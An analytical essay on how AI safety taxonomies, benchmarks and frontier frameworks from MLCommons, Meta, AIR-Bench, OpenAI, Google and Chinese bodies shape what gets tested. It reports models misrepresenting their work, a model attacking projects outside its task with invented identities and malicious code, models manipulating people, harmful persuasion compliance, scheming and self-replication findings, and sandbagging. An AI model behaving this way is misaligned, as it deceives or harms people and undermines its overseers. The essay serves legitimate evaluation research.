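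Vidgen and colleagues checked Llama Guard against human annotators on 1,320 responses, half of which it had flagged as unsafe. The annotators agreed with 70.4% of its labels, but with only 358 of its 660 unsafe flags. Because most responses in the full test were unflagged, Vidgen and colleagues estimated a higher overall accuracy of 85.6%, which they considered good enough for a trial.

Meta then adopted the MLCommons list. Llama Guard 2, released in April 2024, has labels for 11 of the 13 hazards. Meta left out elections and defamation because a classifier would need up-to-date facts to judge them, so measurability again determined which categories were included. Llama Guard 3, released that July, added both, along with a label for abuse of code interpreters (tools that let a model run programs), for a total of 14 labels.

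The two lists later diverged further. MLCommons merged elections into specialised advice, while Llama Guard 3 has a separate elections label that covers factually incorrect information about voting. A response that gives the wrong polling day with a disclaimer violates Llama Guard's definition but is acceptable under AILuminate's. A developer's result on "elections" could therefore mean nearly opposite things depending on which list was used.

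A classifier's labels can outlast the list they came from because people reuse the classifier. Researchers use it to score other tests, and companies use it to filter their chatbots' output. If a harm has no label, the filter is unlikely to catch it. A test scored by the same classifier is unlikely to catch it either, so the company can get a good score even if its chatbot produces that harm.

AILuminate reduces this problem by using several models as a jury, some of them trained on human judgements made under its own standard. MLCommons keeps the details secret because a developer could otherwise use the jury as a filter and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. This makes cheating harder, but the test still covers only the 12 hazards on its list. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts about openness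 in AI. Its five research priorities include both "future-proof" content filters and expanded harm taxonomies, which fits the idea that filters and hazard lists depend on each other.

### AIR-Bench: 314 risks from laws and company policies

MLCommons chose its hazards through discussion, while the team behind AIR-Bench took theirs from documents that already had some authority. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) explains how the team read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They went through every line by hand, listed each risk the text mentioned and merged those that differed only in wording. They did not use language models for this in case the models made things up.

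The resulting hierarchy has four broad groups at the top and 314 specific risks at the bottom. Accounting, for example, has its own entry because Google's policy for its Gemma models restricts unlicensed accounting work, even though no other company's policy mentioned it.

The researchers excluded frontier safety policies such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* because they wanted risks that companies legally prohibit their users from creating, which are easiest to compare with prohibitions in law. AIR-Bench can therefore directly reflect changes to OpenAI's usage policy, but not changes to its *Preparedness Framework*.

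Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the list into 5,694 prompts for *AIR-Bench 2024*, an average of about 18 per risk. For each risk, they used language models to draft five to ten prompts, which people then edited. They added two variants of each prompt, one in an uncommon dialect and one that appealed to an authority, for a total of 15 to 30 per risk. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the responses using separate instructions for each risk, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for a response that helped with the request.

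The prompts are spread fairly evenly over the 314 risks, so a topic gets more weight when the source documents divide it into more risks. Legal and rights-related risks account for 145 of the 314, partly because characteristics such as age and occupation have separate entries. System and operational risks, which include cyberattacks, account for 38. The rights-related group would therefore have almost four times as much weight in an average over all the prompts. This difference comes more from how lawyers and policy teams draft documents than from any judgement about which harms are worse.

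The approach did find gaps in earlier benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues compared three of them with the 45 mid-level categories in their hierarchy, and the broadest covered 32. None of the three tested automated decision-making, such as deciding whether someone qualifies for a loan, although regulators in the EU, the United States and China all name it as a risk. When AIR-Bench asked models to make such decisions, most complied without giving a warning. This is good evidence that a new category can reveal behaviour that existing tests missed.

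The low scores need careful interpretation, though. Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated industries such as medicine and law. AIR-Bench counts this as a safety gap, but many people would find a chatbot that answers these requests useful. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal.

#### A category that OpenAI dropped and AIR-Bench kept

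In January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the prohibited uses in its usage policy. AIR-Bench drew on both the old and new policies, so the category stayed in the test. Zeng and colleagues found that the two newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of the military prompts, a lower share than the older versions refused, and they interpret this as an effect of the policy change.

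The dates don't fit that explanation very well. One of the two newer versions came out in November 2023, two months before OpenAI changed the policy. The average refusal rate across all the categories in OpenAI's policies also fell, from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest, so the models had become more permissive in general. OpenAI may have decided on the change before announcing it, but the scores can't show that. The case does show that an outside benchmark can keep measuring a category after a company drops it. If OpenAI had run the only military test and deleted it along with the rule, nobody could have made the comparison.

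#### Has the list kept up?

A benchmark built on laws and policies becomes outdated when they change, so the researchers said they intended to update the taxonomy regularly. Since they wrote it, the EU has published its Code of Practice, and the US executive order on AI that they used as a source was revoked in January 2025.

The list seems to have stayed the same. The version of *AIR-BENCH 2024* presented at a machine learning conference in 2025 still has 314 risks from the same number of documents, and 5,694 prompts. A Stanford index, which hosts the leaderboard, shows releases from June 2024 to February 2025. People still use the benchmark, which is available in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests. The score tracker LLM Stats lists a result of 0.880 for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, a recent model tested on the rules of early 2024.

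### Question quotas in China's standard

China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), one of AIR's government sources, sets the minimum number of test questions a company must have for each risk it lists. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups and requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all of them. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, which concern "core socialist values" and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14, which include commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights.

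These minimums total 1,130 questions (850 + 280), so a company can choose where to put at least 870 of the 2,000. It also needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the same 17 risks, and another 500 that the model should answer. The last set is sensible, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything.

The quotas require a company to ask about every risk, but they don't ensure that its model does well on each one. The standard requires acceptable responses to at least 90% of a sample from the main bank. A risk with 50 questions makes up 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could fail all 50 and still pass. In 2025 China issued a national version of the standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November.

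A longer list of hazards doesn't always make models safer. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* observes that requiring companies to avoid some of the risks named by Chinese regulators, such as "subverting state power", amounts to censorship. A model that scores well on questions about those risks is good at withholding political speech.

### The Shanghai framework: seven areas, then five

In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a framework listing frontier risks with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The lab then ran tests based on that list. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports results for 18 models in seven areas, which come from only three of the framework's four major categories.

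The laboratory sorts results into zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with monitoring. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and if a model crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend development or release. None of the tested models crossed a red line.

In February, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published an update under the same title. They tested 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but in only five of the seven areas.

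| Area | Result in July 2025 | February 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 harder scenarios added |
| Biological and chemical | Could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models markedly more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | Training data with 1–5% bad examples was enough to cause wider dishonesty |
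| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | New tests of agents that pick up unsafe habits from their memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | New scenario in which agents face termination |
| Collusion | Tested, but no zone assigned | Not updated |

The laboratory had been less sure of its 2025 result for biological and chemical risk than for any other area, and had said that it needed more detailed threat modelling. The update still includes the area in its overview of the framework, but has no new results for it. Someone who looked only at the list of seven areas would not see that measurement in this area had lapsed, at least for that round.

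The names of the areas can also mislead. "Uncontrolled AI research and development" is almost the same label that OpenAI and Google use for AI systems that speed up AI research, but the 2025 Shanghai test measured whether a model appears to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. A model's research ability doesn't determine whether it stays in the green zone, so the result can't be compared with OpenAI's or Google's findings on that ability.

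## Persuasion and manipulation: removed at OpenAI, added at Google

In 2025, OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about the risk that people will use AI models to manipulate others. OpenAI had published persuasion ratings for its models since 2024 but dropped its persuasion category in April. Google added a category for harmful manipulation in September. The companies make similar products and made these changes five months apart, so comparing them is a good way to see whether a developer's tests change when its risk categories do.

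The comparison between OpenAI and Google is imperfect because they define the two categories differently and because the EU Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation, came out in July, between the two changes.

### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI meant them as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. In a post quoted by The Decoder, its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

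The category covered content that convinces people to change their beliefs or act on them, whether they read it or talk with the model. OpenAI's main worry was cost. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, while a model can produce anything up to its own level for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore defined each level by the human work that a model could match:

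| Level | What the model can match | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed, or a conversation with an average person | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
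| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI also put its tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) in this category.

OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, so a High rating for persuasion would have delayed its release.

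The gap between Medium and High was very large, though. A model as persuasive as a typical op-ed was rated Medium, while High required the persuasiveness of someone who could change a whole country. A model could improve a lot and still be rated Medium, and it's hard to think of an experiment that would show it had reached High. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them.

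### Tests from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

OpenAI began by testing persuasion on people. For GPT-4o's system card, published in August 2024, it measured how far the model's articles and chatbots shifted participants' opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was more persuasive than the human writing in three of twelve cases, but not overall. A separate test of the model's voice had more than 3,800 participants in US states with uncompetitive Senate races. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, hardly any of the effect remained. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk marginally Medium for text and Low for voice.

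Studies like these are slow to repeat for every new model. By early 2025, OpenAI was using tests that it could rerun more easily:

- **ChangeMyView** is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The model writes replies to existing posts, and human raters score how persuasive its replies are compared with those from Reddit users.
- **MakeMePay** has the model play a con artist. GPT-4o plays someone who has $100 and can choose to donate some of it.
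- **MakeMeSay** has the model try to get another AI to say a secret codeword without noticing the manipulation.

| Test | Model and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Text about as persuasive as professional writing; voice less persuasive than people |
| ChangeMyView | o3-mini, January 2025 | More persuasive than a human reply in about 82% of comparisons |
| MakeMePay | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Received a payment in more than half of conversations |
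| MakeMeSay | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Succeeded in 72% of conversations |

None of these results converts easily into one of the four levels. The ChangeMyView raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. The test also has a low ceiling, because a model that beat every human reply would score 100% and OpenAI still wouldn't know whether that model could sway an election. Kowatek's news post *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* similarly described the models as well short of the Critical level.

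MakeMePay and MakeMeSay use an AI as the target, and an AI may be gullible or suspicious in ways that people aren't. MakeMePay results also depend on whether the score is the number of payments or the total amount. GPT-4.5 often asked for only two or three dollars, which made a payment more likely but smaller. Suppose one con-artist model gets $3 in 60 out of 100 conversations, while another gets $50 in 20. Ranking them by number of payments would make the first look more dangerous, even though it collects $180 and the second collects $1,000.

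OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion in the *GPT-4.5 system card*. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, OpenAI was already revising how it tested for real-world persuasion risks, such as the spread of misleading information at scale. That same week, it kept the model behind its deep research tool out of its API (the service that lets other developers build on its models) while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. The persuasion category was therefore still affecting releases about seven weeks before OpenAI removed it.

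### The removal in April 2025

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to its other rules and misuse investigations.

OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion failed to meet as a Tracked Category. Severity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2023 framework included persuasion even though it was already limited to catastrophic risks, such as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

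Two of the other criteria seem more likely to have mattered. OpenAI was unhappy with its measurements, so persuasion may have failed the requirement to be "measurable". Opinions also tend to shift gradually and can shift back, so "instantaneous or irremediable" describes them poorly. It fits elections better, since a country can't easily rerun one after discovering that a campaign of lies decided it.

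Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's shift to handling persuasion through its terms of service and monitoring, and cited several critics. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, considered the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people in authoritarian states.

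OpenAI's main answer is that it still addresses persuasion, but with different tools. There is a reasonable case for this. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) points out that persuasive models could be used to help people quit smoking as well as to manipulate them politically. A threshold for persuasive ability would treat both uses alike, whereas a rule about political campaigning can target the harmful one.

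But none of OpenAI's three replacements measures how persuasive a model is. The Model Spec describes how models should behave, the campaign rules restrict customers, and investigations catch some people who break the rules. If a new model were far more persuasive than the last, OpenAI might have no test result showing it, and so no particular reason to tighten the rules.

Axios reported that OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk in the same update. Even if persuasion had stayed on the list, a model like GPT-4.5 would have been rated only "below High". The individual test scores would have been the only public sign of whether models were becoming more persuasive.

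### What remained in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI stopped rating persuasion with o3, which it released the day after the announcement with findings for the three new Tracked Categories. GPT-5, released in August, had no persuasion rating either.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 is extremely detailed, covering topics from virology questions to prompt injection, but it describes no test of whether Astra can change what a person believes. ChangeMyView, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay no longer appear.

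Some related tests do appear under other headings:

| Concern | Tests before the removal | Tests of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Changing people's opinions | Opinion surveys, ChangeMyView | None described |
| Talking a target into paying or revealing something | MakeMePay, MakeMeSay | None described |
| Deception | Part of the persuasion category | False reports to users, under "Alignment" |
| Social engineering | Part of the persuasion category | Appears in an outside test of simulated cyberattacks, also under "Alignment" |
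| Emotional reliance on the model | Not mentioned in the 2023 category | Simulated conversations, under "Health"; a separate test for teenagers |

The deception tests are quite thorough. In one, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but has no working search tool. Testers count how often it does not admit this in its final answer. In results that OpenAI added in late September, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it 77.8% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 1.6% for Astra. Another test counts false claims about coding work, such as reporting a check that the model never ran.

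OpenAI justifies these tests by arguing that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and that such deception may indicate a general tendency to put finishing a task ahead of safety. These reasons have little to do with public opinion, and a model could pass all of the tests and still write effective propaganda for anyone who asked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed social engineering when it tested Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges. Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the challenge. In some cases it invented identities to deceive the developers, or made legitimate contributions to gain their trust before submitting malicious code. AISI saw out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

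That is worrying evidence about what Astra might try, but it doesn't show whether the deception would work on people, because other language models simulated the responses to everything Astra did. That question would have fit naturally within OpenAI's 2023 framework.

The tests of emotional reliance come closest to measuring a model's influence on its own users. An AI plays a user over a long conversation, and testers calculate the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. This can show whether the model encourages dependence, but not whether a real person would become dependent. OpenAI has continued to add tests in this area, including a new benchmark called MentalHealthBench in its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

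For GPT-6.2, released in November, OpenAI again assessed the same three Tracked Categories. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on "Blocker Deception", a type of test that the October update lists under deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI has therefore kept testing for deception since it removed the category that once contained it.

### Harmful manipulation in the list for regulators

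OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

The manipulation entry is much less detailed than the others. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and describes three tiers of capability for each, but it does neither for manipulation. In the only sentence about a manipulation tier, OpenAI warns that the tier may change substantially.

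Under its framework, OpenAI runs automated evaluations before release to check for signs that a model has reached a new risk tier. The framework has no tiers for manipulation, so even a very high persuasion score wouldn't show that a model had reached one. OpenAI could still test for manipulation, but the framework gives it little reason to.

OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" because the systemic risk area is so new, but its preference for monitoring after release is probably the better explanation. The legal category is new, but OpenAI published four levels of persuasion in 2023 and rated several models against them. It also wrote three tiers for loss of control, even though it describes most of them as exploratory.

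### What monitoring can and can't replace

OpenAI is probably right about influence operations. A typical operation might use many accounts to publish ordinary-looking posts while hiding who is behind them. Much of the harm comes from the coordination, which a test of a single model's answers wouldn't reveal. Investigators who can see how accounts behave over time are more likely to detect it, and they may also discover tactics that nobody thought to test for.

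However, monitoring can't give a warning before release, and it provides little information about whether a campaign worked. OpenAI can see what its model wrote, but the people influenced by the text may have read it on another platform and never used ChatGPT. The GPT-4o surveys were artificial, but they did measure changes in opinion.

Trends in monitoring data are also hard to interpret. Suppose OpenAI finds 10 influence operations one year and 20 the next. The total may have doubled from 100 to 200 while investigators caught 10% each year, or it may have stayed at 100 while the share they caught rose from 10% to 20%. Neither case would show whether the newer model is more persuasive, but running the same test on both models could.

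OpenAI cannot see how people use the open-weight models it has released when they run them on their own computers. Monitoring for malicious customers is also a poor way to find a chatbot that manipulates its own user, since the harm may occur without any customer intending it.

The Astra card suggests that removing a category can affect monitoring as well as testing. OpenAI checks conversations for dangerous content in real time, using a fast classifier to look for relevant topics and a slower model to examine whatever the classifier flags. The topics come from the two areas where OpenAI has deployed safeguards under its *Preparedness Framework*: biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. The card describes no equivalent for persuasion. The monitoring that is supposed to replace persuasion tests is done separately by OpenAI's investigators, who look for influence operations.

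OpenAI used both testing and monitoring before it removed the persuasion category. When it still rated models Medium for persuasion, it responded with what it called "heightened monitoring and detection", according to Kowatek. Removing the category ended the tests but not the monitoring.

### How Google defines harmful manipulation

Google announced its new category in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a Critical Capability Level for models with "powerful manipulative capabilities". A model reaches the level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale.

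The wording also requires the change to happen "over the course of interactions with the model". Read literally, this excludes using Gemini to write a thousand fake news articles, because the readers never interact with Gemini. OpenAI's old category covered both articles and conversations. Google and OpenAI now both list "harmful manipulation", but Google's level is mainly about conversations, while OpenAI's current definition and examples emphasise coordinated campaigns.

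Google also separates manipulation from persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind draws the distinction. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation tries to get around the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a kind of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief.

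OpenAI's 2023 levels didn't make this distinction. A chatbot that won every argument with accurate evidence could have scored very high for persuasion, but it wouldn't be manipulative by Google's definition. Google's definition seems better at identifying what is wrong with manipulation, and it doesn't penalise a model for persuading people with accurate evidence.

But the narrower definition could miss some of the danger. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which the amount of factual content in a model's answers affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did. They also cite evidence that models can be more persuasive than political consultants or people paid to persuade. If giving people a lot of relevant facts is the most effective technique, someone could influence an election without much manipulation in Google's sense, for example by having a model present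 accurate facts that all favour one side.

### Google's study of 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with a total of 10,101 participants, recruited through crowd-working platforms. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and took place in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They published the full study in March 2026.

Each experiment worked like this:

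1. Participants rated their view on a topic from 0 to 100.
2. Some participants then discussed the topic with Gemini for at least five turns. Others, the control group, read a set of information cards.
3. Everyone rated their view again.
4. Participants faced two decisions based on their final view: whether to commit to an action in principle, and whether to commit money.
5. The researchers explained the experiment and checked that participants had understood the explanation.

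The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal in both versions of the conversation. In the "explicit steering" version, they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit steering" version, they gave it no instruction to manipulate and told it not to deceive participants or make up information. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the study compared one-sided conversations with one-sided reading. This is a sensible design, because otherwise the chatbot might have seemed powerful just because it gave people only half of the arguments.

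The study measures *propensity*, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, and *efficacy*, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with the control group. Google's researchers measure propensity because they consider manipulation wrong even when it fails, and efficacy because successful manipulation can lead people to make harmful choices.

Gemini used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed participants' beliefs and behaviour. The results varied across the three subject areas and the countries. How often a model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how effective it was at changing minds.

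That last finding suggests that an automated count of manipulative phrases in a model's answers would be a poor proxy for the model's effect on people, even though it would cost less than a test with human participants. It also gives a reason to doubt tests like MakeMePay, in which an AI plays the victim. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their view, and that tests with simulated users are only as good as the simulation.

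The efficacy measure counts every change of mind, including those that result from good arguments, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy." So although Google defines its category as manipulation, its main measure of outcomes is closer to what OpenAI used to call persuasion.

The sample is large, but it has to cover many comparisons. If participants were spread evenly across nine experiments and three conditions, each group would have about 374 people. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 7 percentage points:

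1.96 × √(0.25/374 + 0.25/374) ≈ 0.072

A shift of two points could decide a close election, but a single experiment of this size would probably miss it. Pooling all nine would reduce the margin to about 2.4 points. However, the effects differed by subject and country, so the pooled average might not describe any of them very well. (The 0 to 100 ratings may be more sensitive than a yes-or-no measure.)

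Small effects matter because so many people use chatbots. A shift of one percentage point among 10 million users would amount to 100,000 people. Akbulut and colleagues also say that minor harm to individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society. They couldn't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they used low-stakes choices as a proxy. It is uncertain whether the results carry over to decisions about real savings or medical treatment.

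### Did the research come before the category?

Google's research on persuasion and manipulation came before its risk category. In March 2024, a Google DeepMind team published tests of Gemini 1.0 for persuasion and deception, including one in which the model tried to talk participants into donating money to charity. Also in 2024, El-Sayed and other Google DeepMind researchers published the classification of manipulative techniques that Akbulut and colleagues later used. Google's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, had no category for persuasion or manipulation. Flynn and colleagues present the category added in 2025 as building on this earlier research.

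Google published findings on harmful manipulation for its new model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, about two months after it announced the category. These findings appeared in the model card and an accompanying safety report, and they covered efficacy. The March 2026 study added the propensity results and detailed figures for each subject and country.

Google studied manipulation before it had a category for it, but the category probably helped turn an occasional research project into part of its assessment of new models. OpenAI had doubts about its persuasion tests before it removed the category, and it stopped publishing persuasion ratings after the removal. At both companies, problems or progress in measurement seem to have influenced the list of harm categories, and the list then influenced what the company reported.

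Google may have added manipulation to its framework in September partly because European regulators had just listed the same risk in the EU Code. Flynn and colleagues mention collaboration with government and "evolving best practices", which neither confirms nor rules this out. The Code could explain the timing of the addition, but not the earlier research.

### Willingness to persuade

Adding a category doesn't necessarily make a company's models behave better. The safety organisation FAR.AI tests whether a model will *try* to persuade someone of something harmful when asked, which neither company's category directly covers. Kowal and colleagues developed the test, in which the model talks with a simulated person and a second model judges whether it tried to persuade them. The test doesn't measure whether the attempt would work.

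FAR.AI later tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. On uncontroversially harmful topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion 35% of the time on the same topics. Of the twelve models in the original study, only two small, older ones complied more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

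Google had added the category and had just assessed Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, but the model was more compliant than GPT-5.1. OpenAI was improving even though it had removed the category. This is some evidence for OpenAI's claim that rules about behaviour can reduce the risk without a capability threshold, although GPT-5.1 may have refused for reasons unrelated to the change in categories.

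The two sets of results for Gemini are compatible. Google's Critical Capability Level concerns how much harm a model could do through manipulation, so a model can stay below it and still agree to every harmful request. A model could also do well on FAR.AI's test by refusing all the obviously harmful topics, yet be very good at changing votes on an ordinary political question, where it may have no reason to refuse.

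## Renamed, split and merged categories: autonomy, misalignment and weapons

Anyone comparing OpenAI's old and new lists could see that it had dropped persuasion. Renamed categories and redrawn boundaries are harder to notice, but they can affect testing almost as much. The same model may get a different rating, a test may continue even though nothing depends on its result any more, and new scores may not be comparable with old ones.

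A threshold can change even when the category keeps its name. In 2023, OpenAI defined a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025, OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The new threshold is more practical, since no experiment could cover all software, but it is also easier to meet. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, it described an ability to exploit flaws across many well-protected systems. That might not have met the 2023 threshold unless Astra could also devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, which qualifies a model as Critical under both versions.

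### The same model under OpenAI's old and new thresholds

OpenAI made larger changes to its weapons and autonomy categories in April 2025. The table applies both sets of thresholds to some hypothetical models.

| What the model can do | Rating in 2023 | Rating since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help an expert make a known biological weapon | Medium | Below High |
| Help an expert develop a new but fairly weak biological threat | High | No threshold covers it |
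| Enable someone with no training to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Enable someone with basic training to make a radiological weapon | High | Not rated (Research Category) |
| Survive and copy itself outside the company with minimal instructions | Critical | Not rated (Research Category) |
| Find and confirm, on its own, a way to double the efficiency of AI computing | Critical | Not enough for Critical; possibly High |

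Some of these differences would affect what OpenAI does with a model. In 2023 it promised to stop developing any model that was still Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version of its framework allows it to release a High model if the safeguards are good enough. A model that helped untrained people make a known biological weapon would have fallen under the first rule in 2023, but would fall under the second in the 2025 version.

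OpenAI made the biological threshold more precise in one respect. The 2025 version compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. The 2023 version had no fixed date for High, so the comparison could shift every year as search engines and rival chatbots improved.

The first row matters most for comparing published results, because Medium was the rating OpenAI's models were getting. The system cards for o3-mini and GPT-4.5, from early 2025, both list a Medium rating for CBRN. For model autonomy, o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium, while GPT-4.5 was rated Low a month later.

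OpenAI removed the Low and Medium ratings because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is a fair description of its decisions, since it could release a model with either rating, but the removal leaves outsiders with only the individual test scores.

### How OpenAI split "model autonomy"

The 2023 category combined the ability to act independently in the world, including acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, with the ability to do AI research. OpenAI grouped them because it saw autonomy as a prerequisite for self-improvement and for "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control.

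The levels also mixed the two abilities. A model could reach Medium by renting a cloud server and completing a paid freelance task, or by doing well-specified coding work on a toy project. High required open-ended machine learning work on real production code. A model could reach Critical by surviving and replicating in the wild, escaping the company's security, or doing AI research without people.

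In 2025, OpenAI divided this category into three:

- **AI Self-improvement** became a Tracked Category, with High and Critical thresholds.
- **Long-range Autonomy** became a Research Category. It covers carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Autonomous Replication and Adaptation** also became a Research Category. It covers surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.

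OpenAI gave two reasons for separating self-improvement from long-range autonomy and replication. A rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be a distinct danger that is hard to track, and the tests for self-improvement differ from those for the other two abilities. The existing tests therefore helped determine where OpenAI drew the new boundary. OpenAI considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature for a Tracked Category.

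In February 2025, GPT-4.5's system card listed several tests under model autonomy, including interview questions for research engineers, software bugs to fix, machine learning competitions and a set of "agentic tasks". The agentic tasks included basic steps towards acquiring resources. In April, the day after OpenAI announced the split, o3's system card omitted the agentic tasks. It listed the interview questions and bug-fixing test under AI self-improvement, along with PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published AI research.

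Most of the tests OpenAI kept were about programming and research, so the split changed what their scores were evidence for. A high score for fixing bugs had once suggested that a model was becoming more autonomous, but now it suggested that the model could speed up OpenAI's research. The agentic tasks did not clearly fit under the new heading, although OpenAI might have dropped them anyway if they had become too easy.

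Outside organisations filled part of the gap. The o3 card includes work by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, and by Apollo Research, which tests for deception and scheming. GPT-5's card, published four months later, has a section on sandbagging labelled as a Research Category update. A Research Category can lead to published tests, but no threshold applies to their results.

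#### What happens when a model does well

The 2023 framework rated the ability to replicate in the wild as Critical, which had a clear consequence for any model with that ability. The 2025 version lists making replication a Tracked Category as a potential response. OpenAI would then need to write thresholds and safeguards for an ability that a model already had.

The new definition of replication is also narrower. It covers only cases where the model's actions add up to severe harm without using abilities that belong to another Tracked Category. A model that spread by breaking into servers would presumably count under cybersecurity instead. This avoids counting one danger twice, but hacking is one of the most plausible ways for a model to obtain computers, so a replication test that excluded it would leave out a likely route of escape.

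Long-range autonomy has a more immediate role. If a model reaches High in any Tracked Category, the 2025 framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI could argue in that report that the model can't carry out the harmful task on its own. A low autonomy score can now help to justify releasing a model, whereas previously a high score counted towards restricting it. This makes sandbagging more serious, because a model that hid its abilities would make the case for its release look stronger.

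The framework isn't entirely consistent about when these safeguards apply. Its main table requires safeguards against misalignment at the High level only for cybersecurity, and only when the model is used at large scale inside the company. A model that is High for self-improvement needs stronger security controls instead. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this dependence on the cybersecurity threshold, but calls the new version much better on misalignment than the old one, which had a single sentence on alignment.

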